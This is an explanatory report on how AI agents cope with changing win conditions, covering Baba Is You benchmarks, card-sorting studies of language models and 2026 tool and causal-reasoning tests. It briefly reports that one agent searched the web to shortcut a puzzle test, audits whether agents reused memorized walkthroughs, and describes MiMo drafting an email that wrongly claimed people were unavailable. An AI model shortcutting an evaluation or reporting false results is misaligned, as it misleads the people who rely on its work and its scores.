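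The first part of the benchmark, called the Intro after the stage in the game, uses the same eight levels as *Baba is Agent*. Each model gets three attempts at every level, or 24 in all. In the August 2026 table, which Migdał published in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*, five models won all 24: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Another five won 23. Qwen3.8 27B came last with five wins, and Migdał noticed in its transcripts that it tried to solve levels in one go without exploring the board.

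Some of the best agents also explored very little. Fable 5 averaged six turns per attempt, Opus 5 seven and GPT-5.5 eight, where a turn is one exchange between the model and the harness. "Grass yard" alone takes many careful pushes, so these models must have sent long strings of moves per turn. Gemini 3.7 Flash won just as often but took 53 turns. Migdał and Grabowski saw several Claude runs in which the model tried to work out the whole solution before making any move. The interface allows move-by-move play, but some of the strongest models use it mostly to carry out and check plans.

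### The Lake

Models that solve at least seven of the eight Intro levels move on to the second stage, the Lake, with one attempt per level. The August table covers 14 models. These seven give an idea of the range:

| Model | Harness | Levels solved (of 15) | Total time | Total cost | Spent on Sunken Temple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 14 | 2 h 36 min | $53.25 | $10.41 |
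| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 14 | 6 h 46 min | $61.96 | $22.12 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Terminus-2 | 14 | 9 h 11 min | $55.76 | $30.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 14 | 9 h 16 min | $31.42 | $9.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 13 | 8 h 57 min | $102.08 | $8.92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Claude Code | 13 | 22 h 7 min | $8.48 | $0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminus-2 | 8 | 5 h 58 min | $58.17 | $35.59 |

The top four models solved every level except Sunken Temple, a bonus level that none of the 14 models solved. The July post lists 14 levels in the Lake and the August table lists 15, so the scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, "13 of 14" in July and "14 of 15" in August, both mean that they missed only Sunken Temple.

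With only one attempt per level, small differences in the number of solved levels mean little. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the first Lake level, Icy Waters, after six minutes but later solved twelve others, including the bonus level Submerged Ruins. A second attempt might well have changed its total.

The costs vary far more than the scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved 13 levels for $8.48, while GPT-5.5 solved the same number for $102.08. Total cost partly reflects how long a model keeps trying when it is stuck. More than half of Gemini 3.7 Flash's bill came from four hours on Sunken Temple, which it didn't solve. Another third came from Two Doors, which it solved after 2 hours and 47 minutes.

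Progress was also fast within the summer. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved six Lake levels at a cost of $269, and its successor solved 14 for about a fifth of that. The table does not include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of the levels in a set of games with unexplained rules. The August scores probably understate what the best agents can now do in Baba Is You.

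### One human player

For a human comparison, Migdał and Grabowski timed the Twitch streamer Vinny using a recording from the day the game came out, before anyone could have learned the solutions. Vinny solved most Lake levels in under three minutes each and was about 4 times as fast as Fable 5 and 13 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. He also solved the bonus level that no model solved.

The comparison concerns speed more than understanding, and it gives Vinny an important advantage. He played through the Intro before reaching the Lake, so he had already seen the tricks that later levels combine. The agents started each level with no record of the earlier ones. A person can learn in "Out of reach" that the flag is not always the goal, but an agent had to know this from training or work it out again.

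Wall-clock time also includes delays unrelated to the puzzle. Kimi K3, for instance, ran while its provider was limiting traffic just after release. Results from a single streamer, who was also entertaining an audience, don't show how much people differ. The result still makes it hard to argue that the Lake levels are too hard for an ordinary first-time player, which is useful context when an agent fails one.

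### What the harness changes

An agent's score depends partly on its harness. Migdał and Grabowski first used Terminus-2, a general-purpose harness, for every model to make the comparison even. They then found that it discarded the model's reasoning between calls, so the model had to work through the puzzle almost from scratch each turn. Many correct solutions arrived only just within the time limit.

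This flaw could easily be mistaken for a failure to track the win condition. Suppose an agent decides to make the wall the goal and moves the WALL block toward IS WIN. The harness deletes its reasoning before the next call, so the agent sees a half-built sentence on the board and has to work out again what it was for. If the agent then heads for the flag because it has lost its plan, it looks as if it has fallen back on habit.

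For the Lake, Migdał and Grabowski gave most models dedicated harnesses, used a repaired version of Terminus-2 for Gemini and effectively removed the time limit. Because they changed several conditions at once and the levels also differ from the Intro's, the results don't show how much each change affected the scores. Comparisons that hold the model fixed are more useful, and they show that a company's own harness is not always the best one for its model. In August, Migdał also tried Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 in their makers' harnesses. Grok did slightly worse there than in Terminus-2, and DeepSeek did much worse than in Claude Code.

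A harness can also invalidate the test. In *Kimi K3 is Open, Opus 5 is Good*, Migdał and Grabowski tried Gemini 3.6 Flash in Google's Antigravity tool, where it sometimes finished quickly because it searched the web. They went back to Terminus-2, where the model looped on the levels it couldn't solve, at one point making 1,870 tool calls on a single level. They stopped the run after it had cost about $260. Eight of the model's Lake levels count as unsolved because Migdał and Grabowski ended the run, although nothing suggests that it was getting closer to solving them.

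### Memorized solutions

Solutions to Baba Is You have been online since 2019, in text and in pictures. An agent that remembers a walkthrough can win by repeating its moves without consulting the active rules, so a high score is evidence of reasoning about the rules only if the agent isn't doing this.

Migdał and Grabowski had Claude Fable 5 read all 522 winning runs from their July tests and look for signs that the models remembered levels or solutions. The task text never names the game or the level. The models often recognized Baba Is You from the board, but they were bad at recognizing levels. An agent came up with a walkthrough in only one winning run. The walkthrough was for a different level and didn't fit the board, and the agent went on to win by ordinary search. The agents' containers had network access, but no agent tried to download a solution. MiniMax M3 considered searching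 online but wrongly decided that it couldn't.

The audit is good evidence against open copying. It is weaker evidence against a model using remembered solutions without mentioning them, because Fable 5 could read only what the runs recorded. Fable 5 was also one of the models tested. But the agents' play also suggests that they had no reliable memory of walkthroughs, since they spent long periods on levels whose solutions are easy to find online, and none solved Sunken Temple, which also has published solutions.

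The models did remember general knowledge of the game. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, recalled that an object that is both YOU and WIN wins immediately. This help is legitimate, much like a person's experience from earlier levels, but it means the agents weren't discovering from scratch that the win condition can change.

In one losing run, Gemini 3.5 Flash mistook a level called Jelly Throne for another, writing, "Yes! This level is called 'Prison'!" It then applied the solution to Prison and failed, although the objects and word blocks on the board were those of Jelly Throne and were enough to reveal the mistake. This is a habitual strategy in the sense of a default from training, and a specific one, because the model had attached a ready-made sequence of steps to a level's name.

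No rule had changed during the run, so this wasn't a perseverative error. The run also doesn't show that the model would have won if it had relied on the board. The model was already stuck, and because it could undo moves or restart, it risked little by trying a half-remembered solution. The case would be more troubling if the model had dropped a promising plan to follow the memory.

### Winning by a rule the agent has made

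The 2026 results show that current agents can create a new win condition and then satisfy it, which the written plans had left open. The clearest case in the Intro is "Out of reach", where the flag, the usual goal, is on the board but walking to it is useless. The five models with perfect scores won this level in all 15 of their attempts. The models could conceivably have built ROCK IS WIN by accident once, but not 15 times out of 15, reaching a rock each time.

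Submerged Ruins, the Lake level whose starting grid is printed in *Baba is Eval*, is a harder example of the same point. No win rule is active at the start, so the player has to make one. A solution worked out by hand for *Baba is Eval* takes 162 moves. Eight of the 14 models in the August table solved the level, and Fable 5 did so in 11 minutes.

The best agents on these levels therefore don't fit the older explanation of failure, which was that models can't help treating a flag as the goal and a wall as an obstacle. These agents may still have that habit, but if so, they can overcome it when they have time to think and can check the board.

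These wins do not show that an agent would notice a rule change it hadn't planned, because walking to the rock is the last step of its own plan. The displays also help agents keep track of the rules. *BALROG* and *Orak* list the active rules in the prompt, *Baba is Agent* provides them through a tool, and BabaIsBench includes the rule sentences on the printed board.

The closest thing to an exception is an accident, such as when an agent knocks a word out of a sentence while pushing something else. If the agent then carries on with the old plan, it has missed the change, and if it presses undo, it has probably noticed. *Baba is Eval* complains that Claude failed to recognize a lost game, which may refer to cases like this. BabaIsBench's published results give only wins, turns, time and cost, but its runs must contain many such accidents, and someone could measure how soon each agent reacted.

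Sending moves in long strings also makes it harder to test whether an agent notices a change. An agent that sends 40 moves in one call sees no results until all 40 have been played. If the win condition changed after the tenth move, the next 30 would follow the old rule however attentive the agent was. Counting those 30 as perseverative errors would penalize the agent for how it uses the interface.

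A small change to BabaIsBench would avoid this. Suppose an agent has formed ROCK IS WIN and needs at least one more call to reach a rock. Before the next call, the environment swaps the ROCK block with a FLAG block elsewhere on the board, so the sentence reads FLAG IS WIN, and prints the new board. If the rock is to the left and the flag to the right, the agent's next few moves would show which rule it was following. Continuing left after seeing the new board would be a perseverative error. None of these benchmarks includes such a change, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether an agent would make this error.

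## Card sorting in which the correct rule changes without notice

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the experimenter changes the win condition without telling the player, whereas in the Baba Is You tests only the agent's own pushes change it. Psychologists developed the card test in the 1940s to measure how readily people give up a rule that has stopped working, and clinicians still use it to assess the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning and control. Several teams have given it to language models since 2025, and their results appear to contradict each other.

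### How the test works

Four option cards stay in view throughout. Suppose that A shows one red triangle, B two green stars, C three yellow crosses and D four blue circles. Each trial has the same steps:

1. The experimenter shows a new card, such as two red crosses.
2. The player matches it to an option card. The match is A by colour, C by shape and B by number.
3. The player learns only whether the choice was "correct" or "incorrect", not which attribute counted.
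4. After a fixed run of correct answers, the experimenter switches to another attribute without saying so.

In the notation used for Baba Is You, x is the set of cards on the table, r is the sorting rule, and W(r) contains the one correct option. If the rule switches from colour to shape while two red crosses are on the table, W(r) changes from A to C, but x stays the same. The player has to infer the new rule from the feedback.

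That inference is easy because the feedback is never wrong. A single "incorrect" rules out the attribute the player just used, so the player doesn't need the Bayesian calculation that noisier evidence would require. Most prompts also warn the model that the rule can change, so only the timing of the change is unannounced.

### A rule change worked by hand

In the sequence below, the rule is colour up to trial 10, which completes a run of correct answers. From trial 11, the rule is shape.

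| Trial | New card | Match by colour / shape / number | Choice | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one green circle | B / D / A | B | correct |
| 11 | two red crosses | A / C / B | A | incorrect |
| 12 | four green triangles | B / A / D | B | incorrect |
| 13 | one blue star | D / B / A | A | incorrect |
| 14 | three red circles | A / D / C | D | correct |
| 15 | two blue triangles | D / A / B | B | incorrect |

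The error on trial 11 is unavoidable because it is the first after a silent rule change. On trial 12 the player sorts by colour again despite the feedback, which is a perseverative error. The error on trial 13 is ordinary, because the player has dropped colour and is reasonably trying number. By trial 15 shape is the only possible rule left, so going back to number is a mistake, but it is not a perseverative error in the usual sense because number was never the correct rule.

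Researchers count perseverative errors differently. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) counts every error that follows the previously correct rule, so trials 11 and 12 are both perseverative. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) measures "perseverative responses", which are choices that follow any attribute the feedback has ruled out since the last switch. The rate is their share of the trials on which at least one attribute has been ruled out. Trial 11 is excluded because no attribute has been ruled out yet, and trials 12 and 15 count, so the rate is two out of four, or 50 percent.

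Both teams also measure failure to maintain set, which means abandoning a rule that still works. Hao and colleagues count the errors that interrupt a run of at least five correct answers before the rule is complete. Haznitrama and colleagues measure the error rate after the first three consecutive correct answers under a rule. An agent that switches too readily scores badly on this measure even if it never persists with an old rule.

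Under the usual count, even an ideal player makes about twice as many "perseverative" errors as ordinary ones after a switch. This holds if the player never reuses an attribute that has failed and each card has three different matches, as in the table. After every switch, the player makes one unavoidable error by following the old rule, which counts as perseverative. The player then guesses between the other two attributes and has an even chance of making one ordinary error.

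### Four studies with different results

The studies differ widely in design. Hao and colleagues compared three models with 30 people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with 30 versions of the prompt. Haznitrama and colleagues ran ten models three times each as part of a battery of psychological tests.

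| Study | Models | Trials | Rule changes after | Reasoning before answering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, two sizes each | 102 | 10 to 15 trials, whatever the score | no | 27 to 44 percent correct; people about 77 |
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 10 correct in a row | with and without | about human level with text and reasoning |
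| Li and colleagues | the same three, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 64 | 8 correct in a row | yes | four models above people, DeepSeek-R1 level with them |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | ten, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | up to 64 or 96 | 5 correct in a row | yes | most about human level with text, a few far below |

The 2025 scores come from models that are several generations old, but they are still useful for working out why a model keeps following an old rule.

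### Reasoning before the answer

Whether the model may reason before it answers makes the largest difference. Hao and colleagues tested the same models with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning and written descriptions of the cards, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed all five rules that fit into 64 trials, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 4.8 and GPT-4o averaged 4.6. People averaged 4.73. When the models had to answer directly, none averaged more than 0.5 rules.

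The direct answers also show some of the clearest perseveration in any of these studies. GPT-4o averaged 0.3 completed rules and 11.6 perseverative errors per run, which implies that it completed one rule in each of three runs and none in the other seven. A perseverative error requires an earlier correct rule, so all of these errors must come from those three runs, at about 39 each. GPT-4o had about 52 trials left after completing the first rule, so it kept applying that rule for most of the rest of the test. The averages for Claude and Gemini suggest the same behaviour.

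With reasoning, Claude averaged 6.3 perseverative errors per run. It faced five rule switches, so about five of these errors were unavoidable and about one came from keeping to a rule after negative feedback. People averaged 6.87, with slightly fewer switches.

De Langis and colleagues deliberately ruled out step-by-step reasoning. People taking the test are told to answer quickly, in about a second, and the team wanted to compare the models' automatic responses with people's. This is reasonable for studying cognition, but game-playing agents normally reason before they move, so the low scores are weak evidence of how such agents would perform.

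Newer models also do poorly when they don't reason before answering. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested seven small open models, most of them built or adapted to return a decision in a single step. They scored between 25 and 32 percent, where random choice gives 25 percent and people score 50. On 74 decisions taken from two people's sessions, Claude models that could reason first scored 64 to 66 percent. The Claude models are also much more capable in general, so their higher scores can't be attributed to reasoning alone. When Hou let Llama 3.1 8B write freely before choosing, its score fell from 31.4 to 25.9 percent, partly because many of its answers were invalid.

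### More perseverative errors than other errors

Li and colleagues found that people made more ordinary errors than perseverative ones, while every model except DeepSeek-R1 made more perseverative errors. An ideal player would also make more perseverative errors, so this result does not by itself show that the models were more attached to old rules than people were. If the rule switches after eight correct answers, an ideal player would face about six switches in 64 trials and make roughly six errors by following the old rule and four others. A model that rarely slips will make mostly unavoidable errors, and most of those are usually counted as perseverative.

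The other results support this reading. The four models that beat people scored close to a strategy that changes attribute after every "incorrect" and otherwise keeps the current one. Li and colleagues also fitted a learning model in which a player divides its attention among the three attributes and shifts a fraction of it after each "incorrect". All five language models shifted a larger fraction than people did. This is evidence that the models switch faster, while people's extra errors look more like lapses.

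### What the prompt gives away

Small changes in wording had large effects on the older models. Hao and colleagues normally told the models that the rule would use only one attribute, not a combination. When they removed that sentence, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 4.8 completed rules to 2.6 and GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude fell by only 0.3. Without the sentence, a model that has detected an error can respond to "incorrect" by trying a more complicated rule, such as colour and number together, and so search through too many possible rules.

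Li and colleagues used a prompt that comes close to stating the best strategy. It tells the model that the rule changes periodically and that error messages mean "it's time to adjust your rule". The three instruction texts that de Langis and colleagues printed all tell the model to try something else after an error, but only one mentions that the rule may change.

Their original prompt also contains a faulty example. It is meant to show sorting by count, but it matches two yellow triangles to four green triangles, which match by shape. The example for colour matches two red circles to one red circle, which also fits shape. All three examples are consistent with sorting by shape, and a model that learned this from them would start the test with the wrong idea. The mistake can't explain all of the low scores, but it makes them weaker evidence about how well models adapt to feedback.

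De Langis and colleagues changed the rule after 10 to 15 trials even if the model had never found it, which also makes the errors harder to interpret. Between 31 and 50 percent of answers matched the previous rule, and in five of the six models these answers were at least as common as correct ones. Some of these matches may be coincidental, because a model can't hold on to a rule it never learned. The stronger finding is that accuracy did not rise as a model spent more time under the same rule, so the models learned little from the feedback and weren't just slow to switch.

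### Long dialogues and pictures of cards

Accuracy also fell over the course of the dialogue for all six models that de Langis and colleagues tested. The correlation between accuracy and position in the dialogue ranged from −0.28 to −0.51. Correct answers under earlier rules may contribute to this decline because they remain in the model's context. After a switch from colour to shape, the context still contains a dozen trials in which sorting by colour was correct.

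Making the test longer isn't enough to make it hard for a capable model, though. In the battery by Haznitrama and colleagues, seven of the ten models completed all eight rules in the longer text version, which allows up to 96 trials. None of the seven chose a ruled-out attribute on more than 1 percent of the relevant trials, and none abandoned a rule it had found.

Some models still did much worse with images than with text. In the same longer version, o4-mini's score fell from 0.79 with text to 0.28 with images, and Grok 4 Fast's fell from 0.75 to 0.21. GPT-5's score barely changed (0.82 with text and 0.79 with images). A model finishes a rule by giving five correct answers in a row, and its score for that rule is five divided by the number of trials it took. An unfinished rule scores zero.

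A model that misreads a card can be scored as if it had failed to follow a rule. If it sorts by the correct attribute but mistakes three stars for four, it is told "incorrect" and may drop a rule that is still in force. The scoring then records a failure to maintain set, and perhaps a perseverative response soon afterwards. Hao and colleagues tested their models' vision and found that GPT-4o almost always reported six cards when there were five, while Claude described every card correctly. Yet Claude completed only 0.1 rules when it had to answer from pictures without reasoning, so poor vision can't have been its main problem.

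### Finding, keeping and leaving a rule

A total score doesn't show at which point a model fails, but the two error rates help. These are results for five of the models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested on the longer text version:

| Model | Trials to complete the first rule | Rules completed (of 8) | Perseverative responses | Failure to maintain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 0% | 0% |
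| o4-mini | 6.7 | 8.0 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM 4.5V | 6.7 | 3.0 | 68% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 9.7 | 3.3 | 51% | 48% |
| GLM 4.6V | 63.1 | 0.9 | 21% | 43% |

GLM 4.5V comes closest to the textbook case of perseveration. It completed the first rule as fast as GPT-5 and never abandoned a rule it had found, but after the rules changed it kept returning to attributes that the feedback had ruled out. On the easier version, with three attributes instead of four, it completed every rule and returned to ruled-out attributes on only 2 percent of trials. The fourth attribute, background colour, seems to have caused the problem, although three runs are a small sample.

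GLM 4.6V has a much lower rate of perseverative responses but a worse result. It usually took most of the test to complete even one rule, so it seldom faced a switch. Hou found the same problem with this measure. Laya, a small model that chose almost at random, made perseverative errors on 15 percent of trials, close to the 17 percent expected from random choice. Nox, the most accurate of the seven small models, made them on 33 percent. A low rate is therefore a good sign only when accuracy is high, because an agent must learn a rule before it can persist with it after a switch.

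The longer version also varies how much a single answer reveals. A card is ambiguous if one option matches it in two ways. With the option cards above, four red circles match D by both shape and number, so "correct" doesn't show which attribute counted. Haznitrama and colleagues describe one setting without ambiguous cards, one in which only the first card under a new rule is ambiguous, and one in which all the later cards are. They calculate that a careful person might need nine trials to complete a rule in the second setting: two wrong guesses, one lucky match, one more error that shows the match was luck, and five correct answers.

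These variants could show whether a model keeps using an old rule longer when the evidence against it is less clear, but the published tables combine them into one score per model, which hides any such difference. Ambiguity can also help the player, because an "incorrect" after a match on two attributes rules out both.

### What a good score leaves open

The success of the seven strong models shows that an agent can notice an unannounced change in what counts as success and find the new rule. But the test makes this about as easy as it could be. The prompt names the candidate rules, of which there are only three or four, and the agent gets feedback after every choice, so it can succeed by moving to the next attribute whenever it is told "incorrect". In most games, an agent would first have to work out what the new win condition could be, and it might play for a long time before learning that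 the old one no longer applied.

The test is also famous, and descriptions of it are very likely in the models' training data. The prompt that Haznitrama and colleagues used gives its name. Hao and colleagues therefore built a disguised version about alien planetary systems, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers, and the results were similar. Li and colleagues also reworded the task, as one about matching treasure chests. The similar results are good evidence that the models weren't relying on the familiar cards, but they may still have recognised the underlying structure and recalled the standard strategy for it.

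The player also has no long plan to abandon, because each trial is a single choice and nothing the player did under the colour rule makes it harder to sort the next card by shape. An agent that has spent 30 moves bringing a rock within reach has more to give up when the flag becomes the goal instead. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) extends the idea from cards to agents that work with tools.

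Finally, one can describe the task so that the goal never changes. If the player's goal is to hear "correct", then sorting by colour was just a means to it, and the rule switch resembles the change of keys in the MiniGrid test. A model trained to seek positive feedback may well treat the task this way. The card test can't distinguish that model from one whose goal is to match the cards correctly, because the feedback is immediate and always agrees with the rule.

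## Longer tasks whose rules change without warning

Four tests from 2026 use longer tasks than card sorting and change the rules partway through, after the agent has explored a map, settled on a set of tools or worked out a rule.

None of the four tasks gives the agent a new objective. The grid puzzle and the tool test change only how the agent can reach its objective. The machine test and the case decisions also keep the same instructions, but they change which answer is correct, as card sorting does.

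| Test | Instruction throughout | What changes | Evidence the agent gets | Alters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzle (February) | collect three keys and open a door | how reliable and costly actions are, hazards, the agent's position | log entries, failed moves | means |
| Tool test (July) | find a meeting time and draft an email | which group of tools works | failed calls | means |
| Machine test (April) | work out which objects switch on a machine | the objects and the type of rule | the old combination stops working | means and correct answer |
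| Case decisions (October) | earn the highest total score | which factors matter and in which direction | lower scores, results of test cases | correct answer |

A new correct answer counts here as a new win condition, although an agent can treat it as a new way to reach the same goal, as it can in card sorting.

### Three keys and a door

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a puzzle in which the agent must collect three keys on a square grid and then open a door. It sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it, and some of what it sees may be wrong. It can move, interact with the cell in front of it, or use energy to scan a wider area or reveal hidden cells.

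The instructions don't explain how the grid's "rule tiles" work. If an agent with high energy interacts with one, a key appears half the time. If the agent's energy is low and the tile is next to a hazard, the tile becomes a hazard too. Otherwise it turns into empty floor.

Several things also change during play:

- Every 25 steps the "weather" can change, which affects how often moves fail and how much energy actions use.
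- Every 50 steps the game teleports the agent to a fixed landing tile.
- Every 100 steps the agent's own abilities drift, so that moves fail more often or scanning costs more.
- At any step, hazards can spread to neighboring cells.

The agent gets some notice of these changes from a warning in the prompt that the world may change and an "ENV SHIFT" entry in the log of recent events. It still has to work out what is different.

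The table shows the percentage of maps each model won, with the average number of steps in its winning runs in brackets.

| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 (35) | 40 (51) | 26 (85) |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 (23) | 22 (32) | 30 (42) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 (43) | 28 (37) | 38 (73) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 (31) | 42 (55) | 32 (53) |
| Qwen3-235B, without thinking | 2 (110) | 0 | 0 |

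Each percentage comes from 50 random maps and has a standard error of up to seven points, so chance could explain many of the differences between the top four models.

Many wins came before most of the changes. GPT-5 mini's wins on the smallest grid took 23 steps on average, so the average win ended before the first change of weather. The top four models probably finished most of their wins before the drift at step 100. Scores were lower on the largest grid than on the smallest, but larger grids also require longer routes, so the drop doesn't show that the changes caused the losses.

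Luck also affects the result, because the default map has only two loose keys and the third must come from a rule tile or a hidden cell. An agent that adapts perfectly can still lose if none of those tiles or cells yields a key.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tried to separate the causes by turning on one disturbance at a time and varying its strength. They tested visual noise, hidden cells, spreading hazards and teleports on five maps per setting, so a single win changes the win rate by 20 percentage points. The results rise and fall without a clear pattern. GPT-5.2 won almost every time when the game teleported it every 10 steps, perhaps because the teleports helped it explore.

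They did not run this comparison for the weather or the drift, the two changes that most resemble a silent change of rules. In a regression over all the runs, weather changes are associated with losses for GPT-5.2. However, the weather and the drift were both on in all the main runs and both off in the single-factor runs, so the regression can't separate their effects.

The top four models did most of their scanning and revealing in the first few steps and then mostly moved. This is efficient if the map stays the same, but if it changes, the agent is left with outdated information. Qwen3 instead spent much of its energy interacting with tiles and won only one of its 150 runs.

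### Tools that stop working

The *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* has a better control because it compares runs that share the same history, some with a change and some without. An agent handles 90 requests in one session. A typical request is to find a 75-minute slot for two people and draft an email without sending it. The agent has three groups of calendar tools, A, B and C, with five tools in each. All 15 do the same job, but only one group works at a time, and calls to the others return a bare failure message.

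Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. The test then copies the saved session into three branches. B keeps working in one, A works again in another, and C works for the first time in the third. After turn 65, the test splits the A and C branches again in the same way.

A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working calendar tool, uses the supporting tools the request requires, and takes no forbidden action, such as sending the email. The table shows the percentage of turns 41 to 65 that each model completed across its 16 sessions.

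| Model | B continues to work | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

All four models did worst when the working group of tools was new, even though every call to an old tool failed immediately. Gemini scored 80 percent in the control branch, so some of its failures come from the first change, at turn 15, or have nothing to do with a change.

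#### How agents settle into routines

Agents settled into routines quickly. In the detailed results for MiMo and DeepSeek, the share of calls that went to the working group approached its final level within a few turns of each change and rarely moved much afterwards. MiMo and Gemini called the same combination of groups on every turn in 66 percent of the periods between changes, while DeepSeek did so in 50 percent and GPT-5.5 in only 9 percent.

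Some of these routines were clear cases of perseveration. In 12 of its 16 sessions, DeepSeek had settled on group B by the time C replaced B, and whenever it then failed to use C, it went back to B. In some other sessions it had never adopted B. One agent chose A at the start and was still using it at turn 50, after two changes, although A had stopped working 35 turns earlier.

GPT-5.5 usually called the working group but often made redundant calls to the others as well. This gives it a misleadingly low score on the test's main measure, set-shifting accuracy, which multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that calls one tool from every group on every turn completes all its tasks, but its share is 1/3 after each change, so its accuracy after two changes is 1/9, or 0.11. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14 on the branch where C was new, while completing 87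 percent of its turns. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly in a smaller test and completed 99 percent of its turns after the change to C.

The wording of the tool descriptions also affects how many groups an agent uses. In two other domains, the test described the groups either as rival providers or as complementary sources of information. In 53 of 64 matched pairs, agents used fewer groups per turn when the descriptions presented them as rivals. On a cloud-storage task, GPT-5.5 went from using all five groups to about one. Using fewer groups helps only if the agent picks the right one, and Gemini settled on a wrong one.

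#### Why an agent might stay with a failing tool

An agent may have little reason to look for a working tool. In two published sessions, DeepSeek handled the same request just after C became the working group. In the first, it tried two tools from A, noted "All failed", took a time from the supporting time-zone tool and drafted the email. In the second, it tried tools from B and A before finding a working one in C, then drafted the email. Both drafts proposed the same time and room, but the turn in the first session counts as a failure.

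The failure message is also ambiguous. MiMo misinterpreted it as meaning that the two people had no free time that morning. It kept trying tools from A and B and drafted an email saying they were unavailable, which would have misled the recipients.

A clearer message didn't help much. In a follow-up on the path from A to B to C and back to A, the message described a failed tool as temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 0.05 with the new message and 0.06 with the old one, and DeepSeek's stayed at about 0.35. Four or five sessions per model are too few to rule out a modest effect.

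Direct instructions had a much larger effect on the stronger models. The added prompt told the agent to reuse the last tool that worked, switch groups after a failure and not mix groups in one turn. GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. Both models then always included the working group when it was new. DeepSeek could therefore leave a failing group but often didn't without the prompt. Much of GPT-5.5's gain must have come from making fewer redundant calls, since it was already completing most turns. MiMo and Gemini barely improved, and Gemini still missed the new group on 52 percent of turns.

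Agents detect visible failures more easily than hidden ones. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted a single fault into multi-step tool tasks and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3 percent of trials with an explicit error message, but in only 58.8 percent of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials without a fault, so some apparent detections were probably false alarms.

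The user's goal stays the same throughout each of these tool tasks. It also stays the same in the command-line tasks from *When Successful Strategies Fail* by Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), which change the software environment but not the instruction or the test for success.

### A machine that needs different objects

Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, changed the correct answer itself, using an experiment that psychologists developed to study how children learn about causes. A machine lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. The agent has five objects, A to E, and can add or remove one at a time. Within 75 actions, it has to name the blickets and say which of two types of rule applies:

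- Under a conjunctive rule, the machine lights up only if all the blickets are on it.
- Under a disjunctive rule, any single blicket is enough.

At first the rule is conjunctive and the blickets are A and B. After the machine has lit up three times, the rule becomes disjunctive without warning and C becomes the only blicket.

| Objects on the machine | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
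| A | off | off |
| B | off | off |
| A and B | on | off |
| C | off | on |
| A, B and C | on | on |

Testing A and B together reveals the change, but testing A, B and C together doesn't. Because this example has only one blicket, "all of them" and "any one of them" mean the same thing, so no experiment can show that the new rule is disjunctive. The scoring still requires agents to call it disjunctive, and they nearly always did.

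#### Three versions of the same agent

Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions in every run, but the harness came in three versions:

- The basic version gave the model only the task description, which mentions both types of rule but not that the rule can change.
- The second version added a "context graph", which guides the model through four stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and checking the answer.
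- The third version also had monitors. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, looked for signs such as a rule that had worked and then stopped working. If it found them, the harness added a new stage to the graph and told the agent, "The causal rule appears to have changed."

That message warns Sonnet of a change that would otherwise be unannounced. Success with the monitor therefore shows that Haiku can spot the change and that Sonnet can respond to a warning, but not that Sonnet would have noticed the change on its own.

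The basic version, which gave no warning, reached the right answer in 79 of the 81 runs in which the agent lit up the machine again after the change. The version with the graph did so in 74 of 75 such runs, and the version with monitors in 94 of 96. The basic version's results show that the model can adapt without an alert, although Alderete and colleagues call the monitor's alert a necessary condition for adapting because it came before every success in the version with monitors.

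To make the new rule harder to find, Alderete and colleagues ran a version in which the machine needs C, D and E together after the change. There are ten possible sets of three objects. Each version of the agent had 50 runs:

| Harness | Correct after lighting the machine again | Gave the old answer | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 22 of 30 (73%) | 7 of 50 (14%) | 70% |
| Context graph | 31 of 33 (94%) | 14 of 50 (28%) | 68% |
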